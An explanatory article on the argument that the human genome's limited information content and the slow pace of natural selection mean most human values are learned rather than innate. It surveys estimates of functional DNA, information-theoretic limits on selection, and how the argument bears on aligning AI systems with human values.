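# Genome size and the speed of natural selection as limits on innate human drives

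## What is the argument from the size of the genome?

The argument from the size of the genome is an attempt to estimate how much of what people care about is innate. A genome is the full set of DNA that an organism inherits. The human genome can store less than a gigabyte, and natural selection can change it only at a limited rate. Some writers conclude from these two limits that evolution specified few human values directly, and that people learn most of what they value, starting from a modest set of innate drives such as hunger and pain. Much of the recent interest in the argument comes from people who want AI systems to share human values and want to know how much they would have to copy.

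### DNA, selection and learning

DNA is a chain-like molecule that cells copy when they divide. Each position along it, called a base pair, holds one of four chemical letters, A, C, G or T. One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion positions, and people carry two nearly identical sets, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as a template for a protein or some other working molecule. Only about 1 percent of human DNA codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, some is repetitive sequence that copies itself around the genome, and much of it has no known function.

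A mutation is a change in the sequence, most often a copying error, and mutations in sperm and egg cells can reach the next generation. Through natural selection, variants become more common when their carriers leave more surviving offspring, and rarer when their carriers leave fewer. When a parent makes sperm or eggs, recombination joins sections of the parent's two chromosome sets into a new combination. *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), by the science writer Dynomight, gives an example of how this helps selection. Two parents each carry ten harmful mutations, at different places. Some of their children get thirteen and some only seven, and the children with seven are more likely to pass on their genes.

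What a person learns changes the connections in their brain but not the DNA sequence in their sperm or eggs, so a skilled hunter's children still have to learn to hunt. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this separation by breeding artificial neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable connection strengths. Each network trained on a task before the researchers scored it, but its offspring inherited slightly altered copies of its connection strengths from *before* the training. After 4,000 generations on a task of matching items to their attributes, the networks performed no better before training than at the start. But they needed only 148 passes through the training data to reach the target, compared with 1,597 for a network with no such ancestry. So inheritance can produce a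 better learner without passing on anything learned. However, the simulated "genome" listed every connection strength, so the experiment doesn't test whether a small genome would do as well.

### Two ways to count bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities, and a byte is eight bits. Each base pair is one of four letters, and picking one out of four takes two halvings, so a base pair can store two bits. 3.1 billion base pairs can therefore store up to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. There are two standard ways to define how much information a particular sequence contains, as opposed to how much it could store.

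Shannon information measures how improbable an outcome was, relative to a stated set of possibilities. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a stated machine, and it doesn't depend on probabilities. Dynomight illustrates the difference with someone who communicates only by sending one of three rabbit pictures, each a megabyte after compression. The person sends Fluffles half the time and each of the other two rabbits a quarter of the time. Fluffles therefore carries one bit of Shannon information and each of the others carries two, and those bits are enough to identify the picture if the recipient already has all three on file. The Kolmogorov complexity of each picture is still about a megabyte, assuming the compression is as good as possible, because a program that produces the picture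 from nothing needs the whole file.

This choice matters a lot for DNA. If the set of possibilities is all living people's genomes, a stretch of sequence that everybody shares carries zero bits, because it never varies. But nearly everybody gets hungry and feels pain, so this way of counting would leave out the DNA that the argument is about. Dynomight prefers Kolmogorov complexity for much the same reason. No general procedure computes it, though, which causes trouble later. Finding a short program that produces an object proves an upper limit on the object's complexity, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

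### Drives and values

A drive is an innate mechanism that makes some states rewarding or aversive. A value is anything a person cares about and acts for, whether innate or learned. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Rigoli's computational theory of value, for example, defines ultimate values as "abstract rules or goals transcending specific contexts". Rigoli considers it an open question how much inbuilt emotional processes and learning each contribute to them.

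The broad sense is the one that makes the counting interesting. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives a homely list in a comment on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values*: a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbor called Dani, and 5,000 more things of the kind. Obviously nobody has 5,000 genes for liking these 5,000 things. Genes for taste probably have something to do with the chocolate, and genes behind a sense of beauty with the river, but so would a first kiss on the riverbank. (Byrnes would call the items on this list desires and keep "values" for something else, and a fair amount of the disagreement in this area comes from that word.)

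A reward function connects the drive to the list. It is the rule that turns states or actions into the signal a learner learns from. Suppose sweetness on the tongue produces reward. A child who lives near a good bakery will come to care about the bakery, its opening hours and the person behind the counter, even though the rule rewards only sweetness. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's account of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" sets goals and reward signals, and a "learning subsystem" learns from experience during the animal's life. Among other things, the learning subsystem learns a world model, a representation of how the world works, including bakeries.

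### The argument in steps

With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. The human genome stores at most N bits, where N is about 6.2 billion.
2. Natural selection shaped only some of those bits. Much of the remaining sequence could be different without any effect on the organism.
3. Only part of what selection shaped concerns the brain, and a smaller part concerns drives.
4. A full description of what an adult values takes more bits than that smaller part holds.
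5. So most of the content of adult values came from outside the genome, which is to say that people learned it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the size of the genome limits how much information can pass from one generation to the next. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) treats it as an approximate upper bound. This bound alone is not an argument for learning, because a genome can have ample room to list an animal's neural wiring outright. The same paper gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose 100 million base pairs can store 200 million bits, while a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits. For humans, the argument depends on how much its intermediate steps reduce the available information, and estimates of that reduction differ widely.

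The comparison between the genome and the adult is more contentious. In the discussion under Miller's essay, one participant argues that the genome cannot contribute more information than its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold, so learning has to supply most of what is in the brain. Another replies that this seems invalid, because a program a few gigabytes long can generate far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful data, though not data of greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own. The reply is correct. A few lines of code will print a billion digits of pi, so the length of a list of adult values is not evidence that anyone learned them unless the list also resists compression.

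Written out, with G for the genome, E for everything that reaches a person from outside, V for the adult's values and K for Kolmogorov complexity:

K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c

Here c is a constant that covers the shared machinery, such as the chemistry by which cells read DNA. If K(V) is larger than K(G) + c, the excess must have come from E. That inference is sound, but nobody knows K(V) or can compute it. Byrnes guesses that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, and an adult's likes and desires millions or billions. There is no proof that shorter descriptions are impossible, but the guesses are plausible because so many of an adult's likes and desires involve accidents of biography, such as the neighbor's name, that the genome doesn't contain.

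The last step has a different kind of gap. Information can come from outside the genome without being "learned" in the sense that evolution left the matter open. Miller reports that the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out decades ago that a genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. All children encounter falling objects, so no gene has to contain the physics of falling. A contributor to *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* takes this further with an imaginary case. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child will end up with the concept of a bear, however complicated a full description of a bear might be. One can call this learning, or a very compressed encoding, since the child could hardly have learned anything else. Counting bits shows where information came from, but not how free the outcome was to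 vary. People could therefore learn most of the content of their values even if evolution specified many of those values.

Writers also disagree over whether a small innate part must be simple. Byrnes thinks the reward circuitry is intricate, even though it is tiny compared with what develops from it.

### Who uses it, and for what

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope are the best-known defenders of the conclusion. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of their theory by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that are built up by past rewards and activated by particular situations. For example, when a friend smiles, the reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led up to that moment, such as "tell a joke". After enough repetitions, the person values friendship. On Turner and Pope's account, this process starts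 with only "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry". They rely less on the size of the genome than on Turner's argument that genes cannot refer to concepts a brain has yet to learn.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to the argument from a puzzle about AI. People often compare evolution to pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. If that comparison holds, it is puzzling that so little information passes through the genome. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Patel suggests that evolution found good reward functions, each of which might take one line of code, so that even a thousand would take up very little space. He gives the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for every base pair. The true figure is about a quarter of that, which makes the puzzle greater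 than his figure implies.

The most explicit numerical use of genome size is to set an upper limit on the information needed to specify human values. In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Dearnaley argues that a computer with unlimited power could discover those values from the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, some basic biochemistry, and some facts about the Earth's climate and elements, roughly 10 gigabytes in total. It could use this data to simulate people, then whole societies, and study them for as long as necessary. A program that outputs human values therefore exists, and its length is of the same order as the genome's. Dearnaley thinks this limit may be ten or a hundred times too high, since much of the genome probably has no bearing on values.

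Dearnaley's argument is compatible with the claim that adult values contain more than the genome supplies, because he explicitly leaves out history and social context. The simulation would produce people who in time developed customs and quarrels, but their history would be different from ours, with no Charles River and no Dani. The argument therefore limits only the part of human values that does not depend on how things happened to go. It fails as a limit on everything a person values. As a contributor to *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* explains, the length of a reward function is a poor bound on the length of the values learned under it, because complicated experience can produce complicated values even when the rewards are fairly simple.

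This question matters most to people working on the alignment problem, which Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* defines as the problem of ensuring that AI systems "are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values". An influential thesis in that field is that human values are complex. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* formulates this as the claim that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do the right thing without looking at humans any further. If most of that data enters a human being through experience, engineers might hope to write a fairly short reward function and let the AI learn the rest from something like human experience. If the genome supplies a lot of intricate detail, they would have to recover it from the brain or find it in some other source.

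Dearnaley wants the number for a more modest purpose. An AI would not need a complete and correct account of human values at the start if it began close enough to keep correcting itself toward them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, another of Dearnaley's essays, discusses what such a system would have to know and care about for that to work. Assuming unlimited computing power doesn't help here, because a real system needs the information in a form it can use. Dearnaley estimates the useful amount at between about 100 megabytes and a terabyte. The low end is roughly twenty thick volumes on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, since a future in which AI looks after people as well as good zoos look after animals would at least be better than extinction. The high end is a library of ten thousand illustrated textbooks. A comment on the essay points out that an AI trained on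 the internet already has much of this information. For such a system, what matters is how many *further* bits it takes to pick out human values, given everything people have written down, and that is likely to be far smaller than any figure in the range.

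## How much information does the human genome hold?

The figure of 775 megabytes covers only one of a person's two chromosome sets. Dynomight calculates the capacity of both from chromosome lengths: 2.875 billion base pairs for chromosomes 1 to 22 combined, 156 million for the X and 62 million for the Y. Everyone has two copies of chromosomes 1 to 22, so the total is 1.51 gigabytes for a woman, who has two X chromosomes, and 1.49 gigabytes for a man, who has one X and one Y.

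One set of chromosomes is the better starting point for an argument about drives, because the other set repeats nearly all of it. A person inherits one set from each parent, and any two people's DNA is about 99.6 percent identical, even when missing, added and relocated stretches are counted as differences along with changed letters.

The genome's capacity is also a poor measure of how much information it holds, because a string of 3.1 billion A's would have the same capacity and specify almost nothing.

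### What compression can and can't remove

Published claims about how far human DNA compresses range from about 25 percent to more than 99 percent. Dynomight attributes the gap to whether the compression program may use a reference genome, a stored sequence containing everything that people share. With a reference, the program only has to record where a person differs from it, and both of that person's chromosome sets shrink to under 120 million bits, or 15 megabytes. That figure excludes the reference itself, which takes up hundreds of megabytes but is stored only once for everybody. So 15 megabytes is an upper limit on what distinguishes one person's genome from the reference and, like any Shannon count over living people, leaves out the DNA that everyone shares.

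Without a reference genome, the best compression programs shrink a single chromosome set by about 25 percent, to about 580 megabytes. The second set adds very little because it is so similar to the first, and Dynomight's estimate for both sets together is about the same. This compressed size is an upper limit on the genome's Kolmogorov complexity.

Compression saves only 25 percent, even though 50 to 60 percent of the genome consists of repeats. This is probably because most of the repeats are old, and each copy has since picked up its own random mutations, which don't compress. A stretch of DNA that does nothing and has been drifting for 100 million years takes up at least as much room in the compressed file as a gene of the same length. Measuring how much of the genome is relevant therefore requires looking at what the DNA does.

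### ENCODE's 80 percent

The functional fraction is the share of the genome whose sequence matters to the organism, and estimates of its size depend heavily on the test used. *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three approaches to identifying functional DNA. Geneticists change a piece of DNA and see whether anything happens to the organism. Biochemists look for molecular activity at a piece of DNA. Evolutionary biologists compare genomes and look for places where fewer changes have survived than expected by chance. Many regard the genetic test as the gold standard, but it is slow and misses effects that only show up in rare cells or unusual conditions. The well-known percentages for the whole genome come from the other two approaches.

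The largest estimate of how much of the genome is functional is based on biochemical activity. It comes from ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a large collaboration that maps activity along the genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) combined 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types. It counted a segment as functional if the segment encodes a defined product or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature", such as protein binding. By this test, 80.4 percent of the genome takes part in at least one biochemical event in at least one cell type. News reports took this to mean that junk DNA hardly exists, but critics soon replied that the definition of function was extremely loose, as *The Case for Junk DNA* recounts.

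The breakdown of the 80 percent largely supports the critics. Most of it comes from two very broad categories, which overlap. Cells copy 62 percent of the genome into RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's sequence to the machinery that builds proteins (and does various other jobs), and 56 percent of the genome is wound around proteins that carry chemical tags. But Kellis and colleagues, themselves ENCODE scientists, report that for one major class of RNA, about 70 percent of the DNA covered yields less than roughly one RNA copy per cell. Some of these rare copies may do something. Others are probably noise that the cell tolerates, since the proofreading needed to prevent every stray copy would use a lot of resources. The experiments also have coarse resolution. A protein that attaches to 6 to 15 base pairs can produce a signal several hundred base pairs wide. When the ENCODE consortium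 counted only the short sequences that such proteins recognize and the small footprints they leave, the total dropped to 8.5 percent.

About half of the human genome looks like the remains of elements that spread by copying themselves. *On causal roles and selected effects* points out that such elements do have functions, "but for themselves, not for us". A self-copying element with its own working gene would register as active in an ENCODE experiment without helping to build a person.

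Different rules for what counts as functional can give almost any figure in between. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome*, for example, combines 22 kinds of evidence into a probability of function for each position. With a cutoff of 50 percent, a third of the genome counts as functional.

For the argument about drives, a stretch of DNA counts as information only if changing its letters would have some consequence. If a cell would copy the stretch into RNA whatever its letters were, the sequence carries no instructions, even though it is copied. ENCODE's headline figure doesn't separate such stretches from those whose letters matter.

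### Counting the DNA that selection protects

The evolutionary approach comes much closer. It looks for DNA that changes more slowly than the rest because natural selection removes harmful mutations from it, a process biologists call purifying selection.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for that trace in insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. They lined up the genomes of 16 pairs of mammals and measured the distance from each insertion or deletion to the next. In DNA that does nothing, these mutations survive wherever they fall, so long undisturbed stretches are rare and their number can be predicted. The real genomes contained far more than predicted. The researchers took the excess as a sign of purifying selection and trimmed each overlong stretch by the amount of undisturbed sequence that chance would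 leave at its two ends.

What they found depended on the pair. Humans and mice share about 69 million base pairs of protected DNA, humans and dogs about 101 million, humans and horses about 111 million. The closer the relatives, the more they share, because DNA gains and loses functions as lineages separate. To estimate how much is functional in humans *now*, Rands and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

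shared functional DNA = a · e^(−b·d)

where d is the genetic distance between the two species, b is the rate at which functional DNA turns over, and a is the total at distance zero. They fitted it separately to several classes of DNA, because the rates differ enormously. Protein-coding DNA would take over a billion years to turn over by half, and other functional DNA about 130 million. Adding up the totals gave 253 million base pairs, or 8.2 percent of the genome, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.1 to 9.2 percent.

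That interval is too narrow, as the researchers more or less acknowledge. The estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data, since no two species are at distance zero, and on the assumption that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant. If the method overestimates turnover, the curve is too steep and 8.2 percent is too high, and the interval doesn't account for that error.

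The Zoonomia project used a much larger comparison and a different signal. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored each position by how rarely its letter had changed. They then compared the scores across the whole genome with the scores of ancient repeats, which they took to be free of selection. At least 332 million base pairs, or 10.7 percent of the human genome, turned out to be conserved. The researchers could identify only 101 million of these individually, if no more than 5 percent of the identifications were to be false. (In the same way, one can tell from the total number of heads that a pile of coins includes some biased ones, without being able to pick them out.)

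Ponting (2023), who also worked on the 8.2 percent estimate, notes in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* that Zoonomia's total is a third higher and that its methods did not account for known differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome. A region that mutates slowly could therefore look protected when it isn't. But Christmas and colleagues had reason to call their figure a minimum. When they repeated the analysis for other mammals, their totals ranged from 239 million base pairs in the mouse to 359 million in the chimpanzee, and were higher for species with close relatives among the 240, so some of the variation comes from which genomes people have sequenced.

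A more recent estimate, from *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), uses variation among living people instead of comparing species. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so the number of variants at each level of rarity can be used to estimate how harmful new mutations are. The researchers counted a mutation as harmful if it reduces fitness, meaning expected reproductive success, by more than one part in 100,000. By that standard, 9.0 to 9.2 percent of mutations outside protein-coding DNA are harmful, or 7.7 percent after correcting for a bias found in simulations.

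This is close to the earlier figures, but much of the DNA is different. The 5 percent of noncoding sites most conserved across primates account for only about 17 percent of the harmful mutations. Most of the others fall at sites that look less conserved when species are compared, and most have weak effects. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* supports this with evidence that noncoding DNA conserved only in primates shows signs of purifying selection in people today. Newer models are also getting better at identifying the right sites. In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, a model trained on aligned genomes tracked the rarity of human variants more closely than the scores that Zoonomia relied on. Better ranking of individual sites need not change the total much, though.

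Mattick and Dinger (2013) argue in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* that this whole approach is circular, because researchers assume that old repeats do nothing, use them as the baseline, and then conclude that DNA which changes at the same rate does nothing either. If many of the repeats in fact have functions, the baseline is wrong and the estimated functional fraction is too low. This is a reasonable worry about Zoonomia, but less of a worry for Rands and colleagues, who took their baseline from the spacing of mutations across the genome, or for Di and colleagues, who used stretches with no sign of biochemical activity. Each baseline is open to question, but they are different, and the estimates still fall between roughly 8 and 11 percent.

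Mattick and Dinger also argue that DNA which controls genes can change a good deal and still work. Kellis and colleagues agree that a lack of conservation doesn't prove a lack of function. But if many sequences would work equally well, the particular sequence holds less information. So even if Mattick and Dinger are right that far more of the genome has a function, the number of bits need not rise in proportion.

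### From protected base pairs to bits

The simplest conversion counts the full two bits for every base pair under purifying selection. Peck and Waxman (2025) call this the "naïve" method in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* They take a genome of 700 megabytes with at least 7 percent under purifying selection, which gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 average English books. At the same two bits per base pair, Rands and colleagues' estimate of 8.2 percent gives 63 megabytes, and Zoonomia's estimate of 10.7 percent gives 83.

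A position holds the full two bits, however, only if exactly one of the four letters will do. If two letters work equally well it holds one bit, and if all four do it holds none. Protein-coding DNA contains many intermediate cases, because several three-letter combinations can stand for the same building block of a protein. Christmas and colleagues could identify conservation at 74 percent of the coding positions where any change alters the protein, but at only 18.5 percent of those where all four letters produce the same protein.

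Parkhomchuk, in *Information Theory of Genomes*, estimates that the most functional regions of the human genome average about one bit per base pair. The estimate comes from a fitted curve and averages over long regions, which must include some DNA with no function, so it can't simply replace the figure of two bits per protected site. It does suggest that a long stretch of DNA can be densely functional and still use only half its information capacity.

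Spacers, which are stretches of DNA that matter only for their length, are a more extreme case. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of the worm *C. elegans*, raises the possibility that some DNA tolerates changed letters but not added or missing ones. For example, a gene may need to be a certain distance from the sequence that switches it on. Specifying one length out of about a thousand takes 10 bits, while specifying a thousand letters takes 2,000. Spacers matter particularly for the 8.2 percent estimate because Rands and colleagues detected selection through insertions and deletions. If some of the DNA they identified is spacer, the 63-megabyte figure is too high.

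Peck and Waxman's deeper objection to the naive method is that a site can be under purifying selection now even though selection did not put its letter there. They demonstrate this with the NK model, a standard mathematical model of evolution. All members of a population start with the same random genome of L base pairs. Harmful mutations die out and beneficial ones spread to the whole population, until no single change of letter would be an improvement. The outcome depends on epistasis, the extent to which the effect of the letter at one position depends on the letters at the others.

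Without epistasis, each position has a best letter, whatever the letters at the other positions. A random genome has the wrong letter at about three quarters of its positions, and selection corrects all of them. If the genome has L = 5 million positions, about as many as a bacterium's, the result contains 10 million bits, because selection has picked the best of all 4^L possible genomes.

With maximal epistasis, every position interacts with every other, and changing one letter in effect gives the organism a new, random fitness. Each of the L letters can change to three others, so a genome has 3L neighbors that are one mutation away. Early on, many of those neighbors are fitter. But every improvement makes a further improvement harder to find, and the expected number of steps before the population gets stuck is only about

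ln(3L − 1)

About 17 letters change in a genome of 5 million base pairs, or roughly one in 300,000, before evolution stops. The population is then at a local peak, where a change to any letter would do harm, so every position is under purifying selection. The naive method would count 10 million bits in this genome, even though nearly all of it is still the random sequence it started with.

Real genomes can't be much like this, because a lineage that got stuck after 17 improvements would never have produced an eye. But Peck and Waxman note that epistasis is everywhere in living things, so the human genome must contain some letters that are there by accident and can no longer change without damage. The naive count therefore overstates how much information selection put into the genome, by an unknown amount.

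An estimate of how much evolution specified about human drives should exclude those frozen accidents. Copying the drives might still require them, because the organism now depends on those DNA letters, however they arose.

Peck and Waxman propose measuring what they call reproductive information instead. This is roughly how much taking natural selection into account reduces our uncertainty about what an organism is like, if we already know how well each possible type of organism would reproduce in that environment. This measure avoids the problem of frozen letters, but it is very hard to calculate for people because nobody has a list of every possible type of human and its expected number of children.

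### The shortest genome that would still produce you

Dynomight measures the information in your DNA by what is needed to produce a person like you. The thought experiment considers every possible edit to the DNA of a single-cell human embryo, including deleting, moving and rewriting sections. It keeps only the versions that would still grow into a person who looks like you and has the same capabilities, then compresses each one. Dynomight calls the length of the smallest result the "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity" of your DNA. A phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics and behavior. The measure excludes repetition and irrelevant noise. It also excludes the machinery of the cell and the environment in which the embryo grows, because both would still be available to the edited DNA.

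Nobody can compute how much information the human genome holds. Dynomight guesses that one could remove at least 75 percent of the DNA but no more than 98 percent, which would leave 2 to 25 percent. The article multiplies 12 billion bits by 2 bits per base pair and by this remaining share to get 60 to 750 megabytes. But the 12 billion bits already include two bits for each of the 6 billion base pairs in both chromosome sets, so the result is twice as large as it should be. The correct range is 240 million to 3 billion bits, or **30 to 375 megabytes**. The same percentages of a single chromosome set give about 16 to 194 megabytes.

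The range is wide because it rests on a guess about DNA that nobody understands yet, and the true figure could be above or below the conservation estimates. Kellis and colleagues mention that experimenters have deleted large, highly conserved stretches of DNA, sometimes with no visible effect on the organism. Those stretches may have backups, in which case the shortest sufficient genome is smaller than the conserved one. Or the deletions may have effects too subtle to notice in a laboratory. A small change in a drive, such as a slightly weaker fear of heights, would be hard to detect in an experiment but could still matter over a few thousand generations.

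The table converts base pairs at two bits each, so the sizes for active or protected DNA are ceilings on its content.

| Question | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| How much could one chromosome set store? | 3.1 billion base pairs | 775 MB |
| How much could both sets store? | about 6 billion base pairs | 1.5 GB |
| How small a file can hold one set, with no reference genome? | about 25% saved | about 580 MB |
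| How much distinguishes one person's two sets from a reference genome? | over 99% saved | under 15 MB |
| How much of the genome shows biochemical activity in some cell? (ENCODE consortium) | 80.4% | 623 MB |
| How much does selection now protect from insertions and deletions? (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% | 63 MB |
| How much has changed unusually slowly across mammals? (Christmas and colleagues) | at least 10.7% | at least 83 MB |
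| What share of noncoding mutations is harmful in people today? (Di and colleagues) | 7.7% to 9.2% | about 60 to 70 MB |
| What does the naive count of protected sites give? (Peck and Waxman) | at least 7% of 700 MB | at least 49 MB |
| How short could the DNA be and still produce the same person? (Dynomight, corrected) | 2% to 25% of both sets | 30 to 375 MB |

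## How fast can natural selection add information?

Rands and colleagues estimate that 253 million base pairs are under purifying selection, which comes to about 500 million bits at two bits each. If selection adds one bit per generation, as several writers have argued, those bits took 500 million generations to accumulate. Life has had that many generations, since our earliest ancestors were single cells that reproduced quickly for billions of years. But only about 250,000 generations separate living people from the last ancestor they share with chimpanzees, enough to add 31 kilobytes at that rate. Any drive unique to humans would have to fit within those 31 kilobytes. Other published limits are hundreds or thousands of times higher. The limits differ mainly in their assumptions about recombination and their definitions of a bit.

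### The cost of replacing one gene variant

Selection works only if some individuals reproduce more than others, and a species can sustain only a limited amount of the reproductive loss this involves. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane quantified that loss in a 1957 paper that appears in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). His main example is the peppered moth. When soot blackened the tree trunks of industrial England, birds could easily spot the pale moths and could halve their share of the population in a single day. If ten other independent traits had been under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived and the species would probably have died out, though it could have survived the same ten episodes spread over ten centuries.

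To see what one episode costs, take the simplest case, an organism with one set of chromosomes and no sex. A fraction p of the population carries a new variant, and carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a short modern version of the derivation, for small s:

1. In each generation, the population falls short of what it would achieve if everybody carried the variant by a fraction of about s(1 − p).
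2. In the same generation, p rises by about sp(1 − p).
3. The shortfall per unit of rise is therefore 1/p. Adding it up from the starting frequency p₀ until everyone carries the variant gives

D = ∫ dp/p = −ln p₀

D is the total number of deaths needed for a variant to spread through a population, measured in multiples of the population size. Unless selection is very intense, D does not depend on the variant's advantage, s, because stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but takes fewer generations. A variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 requires deaths equal to 9.2 times the population size, and one that starts at one in a million requires 13.8 times.

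In organisms with two sets of chromosomes, the number of deaths needed to replace one gene variant with another also depends on how much a single copy helps. Haldane estimated that these deaths total about 10 times the population size when one copy gives the full benefit, and about 100 times when an individual needs two. He took 30 times as typical. One replacement every 300 generations would then keep the population's fitness about 10 percent below its optimum, which he thought plausible. One every seven or eight generations would reduce fitness to 2 percent of the optimum, which hardly any species could survive. At the slower rate, two species that differ at 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge, and Haldane was satisfied that this agreed with the fossil record.

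Haldane doubted that selection could save deaths by replacing several genes at once. If three favorable mutations each occur in one bacterium in 10,000, then one bacterium in a trillion has all three, and its descendants can take over in a single sweep. But −ln of one in a trillion is exactly three times −ln of one in 10,000, so the sweep requires as many deaths as three separate replacements. This argument is correct for bacteria that only copy themselves.

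### Kimura's conversion into bits

The expression −ln p₀ looks a lot like Shannon information. A variant that makes no difference to fitness can still take over by luck, and its chance of doing so equals its starting frequency. When selection makes a variant at one in 10,000 take over, it has brought about something with a probability of one in 10,000, which carries 13.3 bits. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, turned this into a rate:

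H = L/ln 2

H is the information gained per generation, in bits. L is the substitutional load, the loss of fitness due to replacements still in progress.

The value he used for L comes from *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960). It combines Haldane's guess of one replacement per 300 generations with Kimura's own hypothesis that mutation rates and the dominance of harmful genes evolve to minimize the total load. The result is L = 0.199, or 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated a total of about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared. That implies an average generation of about a year and a half.

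So 0.29 is an estimate of the usual pace, and it depends on Haldane's guess. The formula would give a higher rate for a species that could bear a higher load.

Kimura's bits also differ from the bits stored in DNA. At 0.29 bits per generation, a replacement that takes 300 generations adds 87 bits by his measure, but if it changes one letter, it alters at most two bits of stored sequence. The rest reflects how unlikely that rare variant was to replace the others. If each of the roughly one million replacements since the Cambrian changed a single letter, together they altered less than 300 kilobytes of sequence.

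### Worden's limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit that he first published in 1995. If couples have n offspring on average, a species can gain at most about

log₂(n/2) bits per generation

In a stable population, two of each couple's n offspring survive to replace their parents. Even if every death were selective, selection would pick out only one in n/2 of the young, which takes log₂(n/2) bits. Four offspring per couple allow one bit, and sixteen allow three. Worden concedes that his proof, which also tries to cover sex and populations that split into groups, isn't rigorous.

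He counts only information that shows in bodies and behavior, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype, so a DNA change with no observable effect doesn't count. The quantity measures how narrowly a species clusters around particular outcomes. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while all of another has blue, the second species has one bit more. If one species weighs 50 kilograms give or take 10 and another weighs 50 give or take 5, the second again has one bit more. The limit applies to long-run averages, because a species can briefly exceed it by regaining a lost organ. For example, a mole's descendants might regain eyes in a few generations if their DNA still contained the instructions.

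The limit applies to all traits combined, so the more information selection adds for the immune system, the less it can add for the brain. Worden infers that the human brain contains very little design that other primates lack. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* adopts the figure of one bit per generation for mammals as a step in deriving a limit of 25 megabytes on the whole genome.

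Selection also acts on sperm, eggs and embryos, so the limit is higher if n counts every conception as an offspring. These early losses reduce later reproduction very little. Haldane pointed out that in some species the failure of a few eggs or seeds barely affects the capacity to increase, and that mice lose many embryos even when no lethal genes are involved. A human couple who lose an embryo in the second week can usually conceive again within months. However, many of these losses come from new errors in chromosome number, and removing an error that neither parent carried adds no information. Early selection can remove embryos whose cells can't divide properly, but it can't act on most effects of a drive, such as whether a person avoids heights.

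### What recombination changes

The challenge to the one-bit limit came from the physicist David MacKay, in a 1999 paper and then in a chapter of MacKay (2003), *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms*. His model is deliberately crude. A genome is a list of G bits, each of them good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and then the less fit half dies. The steps are:

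1. At the start every bit is good with probability one half. Fitness averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2.
2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.4√G.
3. Each child takes about half its bits from each parent, so on average the children are as fit as the surviving parents. The gain is kept.
4. Mixing two genomes also spreads the children out again. Some get the good bits of both parents, some the bad bits of both. The next round of deaths therefore has nearly as much variation to work on, and fitness rises by something like √G once more.

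For G = 10⁸ the standard deviation is 5,000, so the first generation gains about 4,000 good bits. Later generations gain a little over 3,000 each, because the surviving parents are more alike than random individuals. In a large enough population, nearly all 100 million bits would be good after roughly 25,000 generations. MacKay found that without recombination the population gains only about one bit per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) reviews the same contrast and reports that the equality between Haldane's cost and the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but breaks down with recombination.

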